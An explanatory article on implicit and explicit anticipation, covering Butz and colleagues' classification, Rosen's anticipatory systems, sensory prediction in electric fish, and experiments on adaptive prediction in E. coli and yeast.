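# Implicit and explicit anticipation in organisms and learning systems

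## The four kinds of anticipation: implicit, payoff, sensory and state

Anticipation is behaviour, or a change inside a system, that suits a future state before the system can sense that state. For example, swallows leave northern Europe while insects are still plentiful, and a driver who sees brake lights three cars ahead eases off the accelerator. Biologists, psychologists and computer scientists study anticipation in machines and in organisms as simple as bacteria. These cases look alike from the outside, but the main distinction in the field concerns what happens inside the system. In *implicit anticipation*, evolution, design or training has fitted a reactive response to what usually follows, and the system itself makes no prediction. In *explicit anticipation*, behaviour depends on a representation of something future, which may be a payoff, a sensation or a state of the world.

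### One light, four systems

In a simple example, an animal or a robot waits at the junction of a T-shaped maze. A light comes on, and a few seconds later food drops into the left arm, while the right arm stays empty. A competitor also feeds there, so the system does better if it leaves when the light comes on. If it waits for the smell of food, it arrives too late.

An implicit system has one stored link, from the light to a left turn. Evolution may have produced the link because ancestors that turned left ate and the others starved, or an engineer may have soldered it. Nothing in the system represents food or the next few seconds. The turn suits the future only because that future resembles the past that shaped the link.

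A system with *payoff anticipation* predicts how much reward an action will bring, without predicting what will happen. It stores a number for each action it could take when the light is on, and after each trip it moves the number towards the reward it got:

Q(light, left) ← Q(light, left) + α [ r − Q(light, left) ]

Q is the stored estimate, r is the reward from this trip, and α is the learning rate, a fraction that sets how far one trip shifts the estimate. If food is worth 1 and α is one half, the value of a left turn climbs from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, while the value of a right turn stays at 0. When the light comes on, the system takes the action with the larger value. It predicts a value of 0.875 for a left turn but has no record of whether the reward is food, water or warmth.

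*Sensory anticipation* means predicting coming sensations to process them better. Here the system stores a link from the light to an expected smell from the left. This expectation lets it detect a faint trace of the smell sooner and notice immediately if the smell doesn't come. The expectation does not determine which way to turn, so the system needs another mechanism, such as an implicit link, to make it move.

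A system with *state anticipation* predicts future states of the world and uses those predictions to choose actions. It stores what each action leads to. For example, when the light is on at the junction, a left turn leads to an arm with food and a right turn leads to an empty arm. When the light comes on, the system predicts both results, compares them with its current needs, and goes left.

Recording only the turns tells an observer very little about which system is in the maze until the set-up changes. Suppose the food moves to the right arm. The implicit system keeps turning left until something changes its link. The payoff system halves its left value with every empty trip, from 0.875 to about 0.44 to about 0.22, but the value stays above the 0 on the right, so a system that always takes the larger number never tries the right arm. Designers of such learners add an occasional random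 choice for this reason. The sensory system detects the missing smell on the first trip. After finding the food on the right once, the state system computes at the next light that it should turn right.

Suppose the food stays on the left, the right arm has held water all along, and the animal is now full but thirsty. A state system turns right at the next light, without needing a new trial. The payoff system goes left, because its value for left, 0.875, is still the larger one and doesn't record that the reward was food. Psychologists use this difference in devaluation tests on rats.

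### The classification and its awkward member

The psychologist and computer scientist Martin Butz, with Olivier Sigaud and Pierre Gérard, distinguished these four kinds in 2003 as parallel categories. In *Anticipations, Brains, Individual and Social Behavior*, Butz, Sigaud and colleagues (2007) arranged them on two levels, first separating implicit from explicit systems, then dividing the explicit ones into payoff, sensory and state anticipation. They describe implicit systems as reactive control programs, sometimes very sophisticated, that have no explicit knowledge of future consequences. Such a system appears to behave cleverly because evolution or a designer shaped its reactions well.

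The same researchers define anticipatory behaviour as a process or behaviour that depends on the past, the present and "predictions, expectations, or beliefs about the future". *Anticipatory Behavior*, the introduction to the 2003 volume in which the classification appeared, counts decisions, internal preparation and learning as behaviour. Strictly read, the definition covers only the explicit kinds of anticipation. It leaves out implicit anticipation because the link from light to left turn depends on no prediction. The broader sense of anticipation, as behaviour that suits a future state before the system can sense it, includes all four kinds.

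In this classification, *implicit* means that the system forms no prediction, whether or not it is aware of what it is doing. Psychologists use the word differently when they write about implicit memory, by which they mean memory without awareness. A tennis player can be vividly aware of a drilled reaction that involves no prediction, and a chess program predicts future positions whether or not it is conscious.

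*Anticipations Control Behavior* (Butz and Hoffmann, 2002) describes an experiment by the psychologist Wilfried Kunde that gives evidence of prediction. Participants pressed a key hard when they saw one colour and softly when they saw another. In one condition, a hard press set off a loud tone and a soft press set off a quiet one. In the other, Kunde reversed the pairing. People responded about 50 milliseconds faster when press and tone matched. The tone sounded only after the press had begun, and the colours and presses were the same in both conditions, so the delay must have come from anticipating the tone. A control experiment ruled out the possibility that the colours had simply become linked with the tones.

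Kunde's result is good evidence for explicit anticipation, but it also shows that the classification mixes two criteria. "Payoff" refers to what a system predicts, while "sensory", as Butz and colleagues use it, refers to what the prediction is for, which is helping perception. A predicted tone that affects the choice of a key press is sensory in content but counts as state anticipation by use. The content and use of a system's predictions are therefore worth considering separately.

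Payoff anticipation is the more serious difficulty. Butz and colleagues count it as explicit and identify it with *model-free reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns the value of actions directly from reward without learning how the world changes. The update rule in the maze is a one-step version of this. But two years earlier, a report that Butz worked on for the European research project MindRACES (2005) had called the same kind of action-value prediction "just a simple form of implicit anticipation". *Anticipatory Artificial Intelligence*, a later survey, also cites reinforcement learning as an example of implicit anticipation. Butz and Hoffmann had said in 2002 that model-free learning simulates pure stimulus–response behaviour, which also suggests that its anticipation is implicit.

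One argument for classifying stored values as implicit is that, when the light comes on, a stored 0.875 has the same effect on the choice as a strong link from light to left turn. The argument for classifying them as explicit comes from learning. The term r − Q in the update rule is an error, the difference between the reward received and the reward the system had estimated. Only an estimate of something can be in error, whereas a link is just strong or weak. On balance, the 2007 placement seems better for learners that store values. It does not extend to model-free learners that store only a preference for each action and no estimate of reward, which look implicit by anyone's criterion.

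### Sensory anticipation in electric fish

Mormyrids are African freshwater fish that live in murky water and sense their surroundings electrically. An organ in the tail emits brief, weak pulses. Some receptors in the skin respond to the faint, slow electric fields of other animals, and the fish uses them to find prey. The fish's own pulse also strongly activates these receptors, so every discharge could mask the signals from prey. But each pulse starts with a command from the brain, and a copy of that command provides useful information to the electrosensory lobe, the first brain region to process input from the receptors.

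The neurophysiologist Curtis Bell tested what the copy does in a 1981 paper, *An Efference Copy Which Is Modified by Reafferent Input*. He gave the fish curare, a drug that blocks the signal from nerve to muscle and, in these fish, also silences the electric organ. The brain went on issuing its command, but no pulse followed. Bell replaced the pulse with an artificial electrical stimulus at a fixed delay after each command while recording from cells in the electrosensory lobe.

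At first, the command alone had little effect on these cells. After Bell had paired it with the stimulus for some minutes, the command alone produced roughly the reverse of the cells' response to the stimulus. Cells that the stimulus had excited fell silent when it would have come, and cells that it had inhibited fired. The effect faded without further pairing, and pairing the command with a different stimulus produced a different response. Researchers call the learned response a negative image, because adding it to the real input cancels the part the fish itself caused and leaves whatever is new.

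A simple rule is enough to build such an image. Let s(τ) be the effect of the sensory input on a cell at a delay τ after the command, and n(τ) the effect of the command signal at the same delay. After each command, the command's contribution shifts a little against the total:

n(τ) ← n(τ) − η [ s(τ) + n(τ) ]

where η is a small learning rate. The shifts stop when n(τ) = −s(τ), which is the negative image. Bell, Victor Han and two colleagues found a mechanism of about this shape in slices of the electrosensory lobe in 1997. Input to a cell became weaker when the cell fired a certain kind of spike within about 60 milliseconds after the input began. Inputs that arrive just before the cell is excited lose strength, and the excitation shrinks.

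The negative image matches a particular coming sensation in timing and sign, changes when that sensation changes, and serves to cancel it when it arrives, so it is more than a learned reflex linking a command to an inhibitory signal. It also passes the functional test that Chrisley proposes in *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems*, which counts a state as an anticipation if it guides behaviour in the way characteristic of anticipations. It is a very clear case of sensory anticipation because it predicts no reward and selects no action, and Bell's paralysed fish had no action to select.

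Engineers use the same comparison between expected and actual input. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, predicts each measurement and then corrects its estimate by the difference. Butz and colleagues add that a large difference can also serve as a surprise signal that triggers a quick reaction or directs learning to the part of the world that the system predicts badly.

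### Rosen's definition and the runnable model

An older definition comes from theoretical biology. Rosen's *Anticipatory Systems* (2012, first published in 1985) defines an anticipatory system as one containing "a predictive model of itself and/or of its ...", as Chrisley quotes it from the first edition. The model lets the system change state now in accord with what the model predicts for a later moment. Taken literally, an anticipatory system is one whose present change depends on future circumstances, and science excludes such systems because a cause cannot come after its effect. Rosen avoids this problem by making the change depend on a prediction, which exists in the present.

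In symbols, a reactive system follows

x(t+1) = f( x(t) )

and an anticipatory one follows

x(t+1) = f( x(t), x\*(t+1, t) )

where x(t) is the system's state at time t and x\*(t+1, t) is the state that the system predicts at time t for time t+1. Chrisley's addition is the second time index. An anticipation has a date on which it occurs and a date that it concerns, and a system can revise its view of the same future date as that date comes closer. Chrisley also insists that the equation describe real causal dependence inside the system. A stone does not become anticipatory because somebody finds it convenient to describe it with a starred term.

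According to Rosen, the actual stimulus is the prediction, not the initial data. In the maze, the implicit system turns left because of the light, while Rosen's system does so because of the food its model predicts from the light.

It may look as if Rosen and the 2007 classification draw one line in different words. They do not, and payoff anticipation is where they part. A payoff system is explicit for Butz and colleagues, since its choice depends on a predicted reward. But it contains no model of how the maze behaves. One could stretch a point and call 0.875 a tiny model of the environment, on the ground that reward is something the environment delivers. The stretch fails as soon as one asks for a second step. MindRACES describes a world model as a pair of functions:

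y(t+1) = ST( y(t), a(t) )   and   r(t+1) = R( y(t), a(t) )

A system with state anticipation uses two functions. The first takes the present state y and an action a and returns the next state, and the second returns the reward. The system can predict several steps ahead by feeding each predicted state back into the first function with another action. The payoff system's Q also takes a state and an action, but it returns only a number, so the system has no predicted state to feed back in.

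This is the property that the term *runnable model* picks out. A runnable model is an internal process that the system can start from a given or imagined state to produce what would follow. Soto-Astorga and Letelier, in *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*, set out Rosen's own version of the requirement. Let b be the state of some part of the world, T the change that part undergoes over an interval, e the encoding of the world's state into the model, and M the model's own step. The model predicts if

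e( T(b) ) = M( e(b) )

In the maze, b is the lit junction with both arms empty. After a few seconds, the world moves to T(b), with food on the left. The system could wait to observe and encode T(b), or it could encode b now and let the model M take its step. If both routes end in the same internal state, the model's prediction is correct. The prediction is useful only if M finishes before T does. The definition of a runnable model also requires that the model can start from an imagined state. A system that can start only from its actual state can forecast, but it cannot work out what would happen if the light came on while it stood at the far end of the right arm.

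| Kind | What the system predicts | Side in the 2007 classification | Runnable model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | Nothing | Implicit | No |
| Payoff | The reward an action will bring | Explicit | No |
| Sensory | A coming sensation | Explicit | Not necessarily |
| State | A future state of the world | Explicit | Needed for planning, not for every use |

The third row is based on Bell's experiments with electric fish, in which a real command triggers the negative image. Nothing in them suggests that the lobe can start the process for a pulse the fish only might emit. The fourth row is qualified because of what engineers call an inverse model. This takes the present state and a desired state and returns a movement, without simulating the states in between. Butz and colleagues report evidence from psychology that an image of the goal comes before an action and triggers it, which uses a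 future state but need not involve simulating anything forward.

Rosen's line also departs from the 2007 one in the other direction, because he held that much biological behaviour, perhaps most of it, is model-based, from the molecular level up. One example in the book is forward activation, in which a substance near the start of a chain of chemical reactions speeds up an enzyme that works several steps later. The enzyme is then already running faster when the extra material reaches it. For Rosen, the fixed relation between the early substance and the later load serves as a model. Butz and colleagues would presumably call the same pathway a well-made reaction and classify it as implicit anticipation. Soto-Astorga and Letelier allow for such cases by saying that the model need not be a separate part and may be spread through the organisation of the whole system. Rosen's sense of "model" is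 therefore much broader than "runnable model", and claims that some simple organism "contains a predictive model" often rely on the broader sense.

The restriction in the 2007 work is hardly uniform either. In a background statement on anticipation, the University of Tübingen says that all the approaches it surveys require an internal model containing the results of actions, which would exclude payoff anticipation. *The many aspects of anticipation* suggests why usage in the literature keeps shifting, by separating two levels of analysis, one for anticipation as an observable phenomenon and one for the internal structure that makes a system anticipatory. Writers who agree on every fact about the maze can therefore still disagree about which systems in it anticipate.

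### What "foresight" adds

A system can run its model at the moment of choice, as in planning, or offline. Full planning takes a lot of computation because the options multiply. With two possible turns at each junction, looking ten junctions ahead means simulating 1,024 routes. Preventive state anticipation, as Butz and colleagues call it, takes less computation because the system simulates only what it would do by habit, ten steps for ten junctions, and intervenes if the habit leads somewhere bad. In Dyna, a design by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, a system simulates actions offline with its learned model and uses the simulated rewards to update the same kind of values that a payoff system stores. When it has to choose, it may then only need to look up a value.

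*Foresight* is a stronger term than anticipation because it implies that the animal itself looked ahead. When an animal with an innate link turns left at the light, its behaviour suits the future, but the animal did not look ahead at any point in its lifetime. The link exists because natural selection favoured the variants whose behaviour suited the conditions they actually met. It is disputed whether foresight requires only a predicted payoff, a model that can be run, or a model that is run at the moment of choice. The Dyna system is a difficult case for the last condition, because it can run its model one night and act on the result the next day.

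Behaviour alone seldom shows which kind of anticipation produced it. Butz and colleagues point out that an observer often cannot tell whether a choice was planned on the spot or rehearsed beforehand. To distinguish the mechanisms, an experimenter has to change the world so that they would produce different behaviour, for example by moving the food to the other arm, or look inside the system for the prediction, as Bell did.

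## Gut bacteria and yeast that prepare for the next change

Microbes suit both methods because an experimenter can reverse the order of events in a flask for a hundred generations, and can measure which genes the cells have switched on at any moment. Several species switch on genes for conditions that have not yet arrived. Microbiologists call this *adaptive prediction*, an evolved response to one stimulus that prepares the cell for another that usually follows. The name is a little misleading, because nothing in the cell has to form a prediction. Adaptive prediction is a kind of implicit anticipation, like that of the maze system with one stored link from the light to a left turn.

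### Warming as a sign that oxygen will run out

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* alternates between the intestines of mammals and the soil, sediment and water outside them. When a mammal swallows a cell, the temperature around it jumps from below 30°C to 37°C in the mouth. Oxygen runs low only later, further down the gut, so warming is a good sign that oxygen is about to disappear. A cell needs different proteins to live with and without oxygen, and making them takes time. If it starts only after oxygen falls, it will at first have the wrong proteins for competing in the gut.

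Biologists usually explain such responses as homeostasis, in which a cell senses a disturbance and acts to restore its internal state. Tagkopoulos et al. (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, questioned whether this explanation is sufficient. Reacting works for random changes, and a circadian clock works for regular changes such as sunrise. But a change that looks random on its own can still be predictable from an earlier change. They reasoned that if *E. coli* exploits this, warming alone should trigger a response similar to the one for oxygen loss, even when oxygen is plentiful.

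The researchers grew the bacteria in vessels with controlled temperature and oxygen and measured gene activity across the whole genome after each change. They compared responses using the correlation coefficient r, which is near 1 when two changes shift the same genes in the same direction, near 0 when the shifts are unrelated and negative when they are opposed. The response to oxygen loss had a correlation of 0.39 with the response to warming from 25°C to 37°C, −0.06 with the response to ultraviolet light and 0.11 with the response to osmotic stress, which is caused by a high concentration of dissolved substances. The similarity between the responses to warming and oxygen loss is therefore unlikely to be a general stress response. It is also far from complete, since an r of 0.39 means that the two responses share only about 15 per cent of their variation from gene to gene.

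The shared part includes the genes that matter most for the hypothesis. In a medium with 18 per cent dissolved oxygen, warming turned down the genes for the citric acid cycle, a central pathway of aerobic respiration, and for cytochrome bo3, an enzyme that *E. coli* uses to respire when oxygen is plentiful. It turned up the genes for cytochrome bd, which *E. coli* uses to respire when oxygen is scarce. Cutting back the equipment for using oxygen while oxygen is still available looks like a mistake as a reaction to present conditions, but it makes sense if low oxygen usually follows warming.

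The link also runs the other way, which is harder to explain as preparation. When Tagkopoulos et al. removed the oxygen, the cells switched on genes that protect against heat, even though in the gut the heat comes before the oxygen drops. Tagkopoulos et al. suggest that the bacterium also combines the two signs as stronger evidence of where it is now. On that reading, the wiring serves partly to detect the gut and only partly to predict what comes next.

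### Reversing the order of events

Another possible explanation is that the two responses share some chemistry, so a cell cannot have one without the other. Chemistry does link some processes, such as photosynthesis and nitrogen fixation. Photosynthesis releases oxygen, which damages the enzymes that fix nitrogen, so cyanobacteria that do both must separate them in space or time, whatever their habitat.

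Tagkopoulos et al. tested this by growing *E. coli* in conditions that reversed the usual link between temperature and oxygen. The cells started cold and without oxygen. The temperature rose from 25°C to 37°C, and 40 minutes later the oxygen rose from 0 to 21 per cent. Later the temperature fell again, and the oxygen fell 40 minutes after that. The researchers chose the lengths of the phases at random. Under these conditions the inherited response is the opposite of what the cells need, because warming shuts down aerobic respiration shortly before oxygen arrives.

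The population improved in fewer than a hundred generations. Its growth rate in the warm, oxygen-rich phase rose by more than 50 per cent, while growth in the cold phase without oxygen hardly changed. The advantage over the ancestral strain was largest just after the oxygen came on, when a cell that had not shut down its respiration would gain most. The evolved strain's gene activity after warming also resembled the oxygen-loss response less than the ancestors' did. Sixteen minutes after warming, the correlation with that response was 0.53 in the ancestors and 0.19 in the evolved strain. At 44 minutes, the figures were 0.39 and 0.06.

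Selection could not have separated the two responses so quickly, or perhaps at all, if a fixed biochemical constraint tied them together. The cells evidently can warm up without preparing for low oxygen, so the link is a matter of regulation that evolution can alter. The experiment doesn't identify the habitat that produced the link, and Tagkopoulos et al. concede that some unknown feature of life in the wild, other than entry into the gut, could be responsible. They also didn't measure whether the response helps a cell when the events come in their natural order.

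### How a decaying protein can store a delay

The same researchers asked whether networks of chemical reactions could evolve such behaviour from a random start. They wrote a simulation called Evolution in Variable Environment, in which each organism is a network of genes, RNA molecules and proteins. Genes make RNA, RNA makes proteins, and some proteins can be modified. Mutations change reaction rates, add or delete components and rewire the links between them. An organism feeds by making a response protein while food is present, but making the protein uses energy. Organisms that collect more energy multiply and displace those with the least.

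One simulated environment had two signals. Food became abundant shortly after either signal appeared alone, but not after both appeared together. Under this delayed *exclusive or* rule, an organism had to tell one signal from two and then wait. For about 1,100 epochs, no organism evolved a useful response. Then a lineage arose that responded loosely to the first signal when the second was absent. A better but unstable solution appeared and vanished. The final improvement came after a mutation duplicated a gene, which allowed the copy to evolve separately.

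The winning network had 31 links. Tagkopoulos et al. removed links one after another until any further loss cut fitness by more than 5 per cent, which left 11. The working of the delay is visible in that smaller network:

1. The first signal speeds up production of a protein, P2.
2. P2 switches on a gene whose RNA makes another protein, P1. P1 is the raw material for the response protein, but it still needs a chemical modification.
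3. P2 also blocks that modification. While the signal lasts, P1 accumulates and does nothing.
4. When the signal ends, production of P2 stops. P2 breaks down quickly, the block lifts, and P1 turns into the response protein as the food arrives.
5. The response protein then switches off the gene that started the process.

The second signal works the same way through a different protein, P0. When both signals are present, each converts the other's protein into an inactive form, so P1 never builds up and the organism doesn't waste energy preparing for a meal that will not come.

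The waiting time depends on how fast P2 decays. If P2 starts at an amount A, breaks down at rate k and stops blocking once it falls below a threshold θ, the delay is

delay = (1/k) ln( A / θ )

Suppose P2 starts at 16 times the threshold and half of it disappears every 100 time units. It takes four halvings to reach the threshold, so the response comes 400 units after the signal ends. A mutation that makes P2 less stable, with a half-life of 50 units, shortens the delay to 200 units. Selection can therefore tune the timing by changing P2's half-life. The RNA that makes P1 decays slowly, which helps keep the organism on standby after the signal has gone.

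The delay in this network matches the delay in the environment. Tagkopoulos et al. call such networks internal representations, but whether the term fits depends on how much one requires of a model. Nothing in the network represents food until the food can be harvested, and the waiting time is encoded only in the stability of a molecule.

### Lactose before maltose, heat before oxidative damage

The warming experiments did not settle whether preparing helps the cell. Mitchell, Romano and colleagues addressed that question in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms* (2009), using two cases in which one stimulus comes before another. Mitchell's doctoral thesis at the Weizmann Institute of Science, *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning* (2009), describes the experiments in detail.

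In the gut, *E. coli* meets the milk sugar lactose near the start of the small intestine and the sugar maltose further down, about three hours later by the estimate Mitchell used. The bacterium needs different proteins to use each sugar. Mitchell measured how active the genes for these proteins were by using bacteria in which a gene's control region also drove production of a fluorescent protein. Lactose switched on the maltose genes, on average to a little over a third of their full level, but maltose had no effect on the lactose genes.

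Many genes respond to more than one condition, so this pattern alone is weak evidence of preparation. Mitchell set three conditions that a response should meet to count as preparation favoured by natural selection. First, exposure to the stimulus that comes first in nature should improve performance under the later one, but exposure in the reverse order should not. Second, the benefit should be specific to that early stimulus. Third, the preparation should reduce fitness while it is not yet useful, so that only a later gain can explain why evolution keeps it.

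The sugar case does well on all of these. Cells that had grown with lactose before moving to maltose formed a population about 4 per cent larger than unprepared cells, whereas lactose gave only about 1 per cent in a control that moved the cells to glycerol instead. Maltose before lactose gave no advantage, and neither did galactose or sucrose before maltose, although they are chemically close to lactose. The benefit is small, but bacteria pass through guts repeatedly. *Biological Prescience*, a 2021 review, notes that Mitchell and colleagues did not directly measure how quickly the maltose enzymes appeared under the different sequences of sugars. The growth advantage is therefore only indirect evidence of a head start.

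To test whether the early response burdens cells when maltose never follows, Mitchell used three lines of *E. coli* that had evolved for 500 generations with plenty of lactose and no maltose. In all three, lactose now barely switched on the maltose genes, and in the one strain he tested, growth on lactose no longer gave the cells an advantage on maltose. The cells could still grow on maltose, and maltose itself still switched on the genes. Mitchell measured the genes' response by adding unaltered copies of their control regions to the evolved cells, so at least part of the change must lie elsewhere in the regulatory network.

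The second case is baker's and brewer's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, in grape juice. Fermentation heats the juice and fills it with ethanol. When the sugar runs out, the yeast switches to respiration and burns the ethanol, which exposes the cells to damaging reactive oxygen compounds, a condition called oxidative stress. Heat and ethanol therefore come before oxidative stress. People have made wine for some nine thousand years, mostly with yeast that already lived on the grapes and in the winery, so selection could act on this repeated sequence.

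Mitchell exposed yeast to a mild stress that killed about half the cells, then to a severe stress that on its own left about 0.5 per cent alive. He calculated protection as

protection = survival of both in sequence / ( survival of the first × survival of the second )

If the stresses acted independently, one cell in 400 (0.5 × 0.005) would survive both, and the protection would be 1. For heat followed by oxidative stress, the protection was about 45, so roughly one cell in nine survived.

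| Mild stress first | Then severe heat | Then severe ethanol | Then severe oxidative stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 31.4 | 4.0 | 45.5 |
| Ethanol | 3.1 | 5.3 | 28.7 |
| Oxidative stress | 1.5 | below 0.1 | 18.4 |

Exposure to heat or ethanol strongly protects yeast against later oxidative stress, but exposure to oxidative stress barely protects them against heat and makes them far more vulnerable to ethanol. The asymmetry between heat and ethanol is slight, so most of the evidence that protection follows the order of stresses in winemaking comes from the comparisons with oxidative stress. Mild osmotic stress gave a protection of only 1.06 against oxidative stress, which fits the requirement that the cue be specific.

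Mitchell also looked for the genes responsible. About 300 genes responded to both heat and oxidative stress but not to osmotic stress. He tested 29 strains of yeast, each missing one of these genes. Nineteen were more sensitive to oxidative stress than normal yeast, and none was significantly more sensitive to heat. So yeast in the heat switches on genes that it needs only later. This evidence falls slightly short of the third condition, because a gene that doesn't help in the heat isn't necessarily harmful there.

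### When preparing early pays

A cell that prepares pays for proteins before it can use them, and sometimes the second stimulus never comes. Mitchell set out the balance in his thesis, and he and his supervisor Yitzhak Pilpel returned to the subject in Mitchell and Pilpel (2011), *A mathematical model for adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*. The thesis compares two kinds of cell, one that starts making the proteins at the first stimulus and one that waits for the second. The difference in fitness over one encounter is

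ΔF = p [ κ (1 − e^(−αΔt)) / α − η Δt ] − (1 − p) η t₁

Here p is the probability that the second stimulus follows the first, Δt is the warning time between them, and t₁ is how long the first stimulus lasts when nothing follows. κ is the increase in growth from a full set of proteins once the second stimulus is present, and η is the reduction in growth from making them, both as fractions of the normal growth rate. α is the rate at which the proteins approach their full level. After one encounter, the prepared population is e^(δΔF) times as large as the other, where δ is the normal growth rate.

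The first part of the formula covers the cases where the second stimulus follows the warning. A cell that started production Δt earlier has reached a fraction 1 − e^(−αΔt) of the full level when the second stimulus arrives. A cell that waited starts from zero and catches up at rate α, so the early cell's total advantage is its head start divided by α, times κ. The model then subtracts the cost of production during the warning period. The last term is the cost of false alarms.

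Suppose the proteins speed up growth by 20 per cent when the second stimulus is present, and making them slows growth by 5 per cent. Let α and δ both be 1 per hour, so the cells divide about every 42 minutes. The warning comes one hour ahead, and a false alarm lasts two hours. When the warning is right, the gain is 0.2 × 0.632 = 0.126 and the loss from making the proteins is 0.05, for a net gain of 0.076. When it is wrong, the loss is 0.10. If the warning is right nine times in ten, ΔF is 0.9 × 0.076 − 0.1 × 0.10, or about 0.059, and the prepared population ends up 6 per cent larger. If it is right half the time, the prepared population ends up about 1 per cent smaller. Preparing breaks even at p = 0.57.

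Even a perfectly reliable warning can be useless if it comes too early. With the same numbers and p = 1, the gain cannot exceed 0.2, because a cell cannot have more than a full set of proteins, while the loss grows by 0.05 with every hour of waiting. Preparing is worse than not preparing if the warning comes more than about 3.9 hours ahead. The net gain is largest when it comes about 1.4 hours ahead.

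A cell can also prepare partially. Mitchell extended the model with a curve for the burden of production, based on measurements of the lactose genes. On this curve, production at half strength burdens the cell only about 30 per cent as much as production at full strength but gives half the head start. A partial response to an early cue is therefore best over a wide range of values. The model predicts a partial response for lactose and maltose if the delay is around three hours, which agrees with the partial activation Mitchell measured.

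Mitchell tested the formula by switching on the lactose genes of some cells with an artificial trigger up to half an hour before adding lactose, then comparing the sizes of the populations afterwards. The results agreed well with the predictions only after he added another cost. Cells that already carry the lactose transporter take up the sugar so fast that they lose some of the electrical charge across their membranes. He measured this cost separately in a mutant that can take up lactose but cannot digest it. The agreement supports the way the model weighs costs and benefits, although the experiment used no natural cue. The 2015 paper *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* reports the same trade-off in yeast that use the falling level of a preferred nutrient as a cue to prepare for it to run out.

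*Optimized Bacteria are Environmental Prediction Engines* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2018) gives a more general way to measure the value of a cue. It models a population whose cells inherit a chemical trace of past conditions and divide themselves among several types in the proportions that maximize long-run growth. Under certain assumptions about growth, the trace raises the population's long-run growth rate by the mutual information between the trace and the next environment, which is the amount that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For example, if two environments are equally common and the trace predicts the next one correctly 90 per cent of the time, the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 in natural units, so the population grows by an extra factor of e^0.368, or about 1.44, at each step. A trace that is right half the time does not increase growth.

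### Rival explanations

The main alternative explanation for yeast is that heat produces reactive oxygen inside the cell, so the yeast would be responding to oxidative stress that had already begun rather than anticipating it. *Thoughts on the evolution of Core Environmental Responses in yeasts* (2020) accepts that heat raises the level of reactive oxygen but argues that this is not a sufficient explanation, because heat does not switch on the oxidative-stress response in *Candida albicans*, a yeast that lives in humans. Mitchell's deletion strains are also evidence against the alternative. If yeast needed these genes to survive the reactive oxygen that heat produces, at least some of the strains without them should have done worse in the heat. However, the heat shock was mild and may not have revealed a small effect.

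The objection that a response may be an adaptation to some other habitat is harder to answer, because nobody has watched these links evolve in the wild. One way to test this is to predict many links from what is known of the habitat and count how many exist. Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022), in *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, considered seven nutrients whose concentrations vary along the intestine. They predicted from the order of these nutrients which ones should switch on the genes for using which others. Measured gene activity matched 67 per cent of the predictions.

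This is weaker support than it may seem. A nutrient can only raise, lower or not change the activity of another's genes, so some matches would occur by chance. The map of the gut was also rough, and for some nutrients Rai and colleagues used enzyme levels in place of concentrations. The match was higher, at 15 out of 18, for pairs of nutrients that follow a similar pattern along the intestine. Association between nutrients that occur together therefore fits these data at least as well as preparation for nutrients that come later.

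Galactose turns the maltose genes down, even though, like lactose, it is most abundant near the start of the intestine and so ought to switch them on. Rai and colleagues caused random mutations, screened 455 colonies and found some in which galactose raised the activity of the maltose genes. In three of the mutants they traced the change to *crp*, the gene for a protein that controls many others, or to the control region of the gene *malT*. When they repaired these mutations, galactose turned the genes down again. So the link could have evolved, but the mutants were 12 to 20 per cent less fit than the parent strain in competition, even when maltose followed the galactose an hour later.

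Rai and colleagues conclude that *E. coli* lacks the link because the link's disadvantages would outweigh its benefits, as the cost-benefit model would suggest. The conclusion is plausible but goes a little beyond the experiment. A mutation in *crp* affects many genes besides those for maltose, and random mutagenesis usually causes other mutations, so some of the 12 to 20 per cent may have nothing to do with preparing for maltose.

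### Building a link that did not exist

Organisms can lose a link between two stimuli in the laboratory, so the link is not compulsory. Showing that a regular sequence of events can create a link requires two stimuli that the organism does not already connect. Mitchell tried this with *E. coli*, giving maltose before heat in one experiment and maltose before lactose in another. After 113 rounds over nearly four months, maltose did not prepare the cells for heat or lactose. Instead, the bacteria had evolved to grow better on the background nutrient, and those exposed to heat survived it better whether or not maltose came first. Mitchell's explanation is that these simpler changes were more beneficial than a new link and spread before one could.

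Other experiments had more success. The Institute for Systems Biology (ISB, 2017) reported that yeast in its laboratory had evolved to withstand a lethal toxin better if they had first sensed caffeine. Mahilkar, Venkataraman and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli*, used their own model to choose a promising pair of stimuli. According to the model, a new link between stimuli is most likely to evolve when being unprepared is very harmful. Whether one evolves also depends on how long the protective protein lasts. If the protein is very stable, cells do best to make it entirely in response to the early signal, and if it breaks down quickly, they do best to wait for the second signal. In between, both signals should control it.

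The experiment used rhamnose, a sugar, as the early signal and paraquat, a weedkiller that causes oxidative stress, as the harmful event. Three lines of *E. coli* alternated between the two every 12 hours for about 850 generations, while control lines lived with only one or the other. At 300 generations, rhamnose gave no protection. By 600 generations, two of the three alternating lines grew faster in paraquat if they had just been in rhamnose, and by 850 all three did, though by different amounts. The control lines showed no benefit. Rhamnose had also begun to switch on *soxS*, a gene central to the defence against oxidative stress, but only in the alternating lines.

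The matching control lines make this good evidence that the sequence itself produced the link. The evidence for the growth differences is weaker than for the gene activity, since Mahilkar and colleagues used three lines per condition and marked differences as notable at significance levels as loose as 0.15. They also don't know how the link works. They found no mutations in the regulators of the rhamnose genes or of *soxS*, only in components that affect much of the cell's activity, including the ribosome, which makes all the cell's proteins.

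### Learning across generations

Mitchell's thesis borrows its language from the physiologist Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs salivated at a bell that had regularly come before food. If the bell keeps ringing and no food comes, the response fades. Psychologists call this *extinction*, and Mitchell uses the same word for the bacteria that stopped preparing for maltose. In the Weizmann Institute's *It Pays to Plan Ahead* (2009), Pilpel said that in microbes "evolution over many generations replaces conditioned learning".

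The results are similar, but the processes differ. A dog's response changes with that dog's experience, but an *E. coli* cell that inherits the link makes maltose proteins whenever it meets lactose, throughout its life, even if maltose never follows. The payoff system in the maze corrects itself by computing an error, r − Q, and no cell here does this. Instead, when maltose stops following lactose, cells with a mutation that breaks the link waste less and leave more descendants, so the make-up of the population changes.

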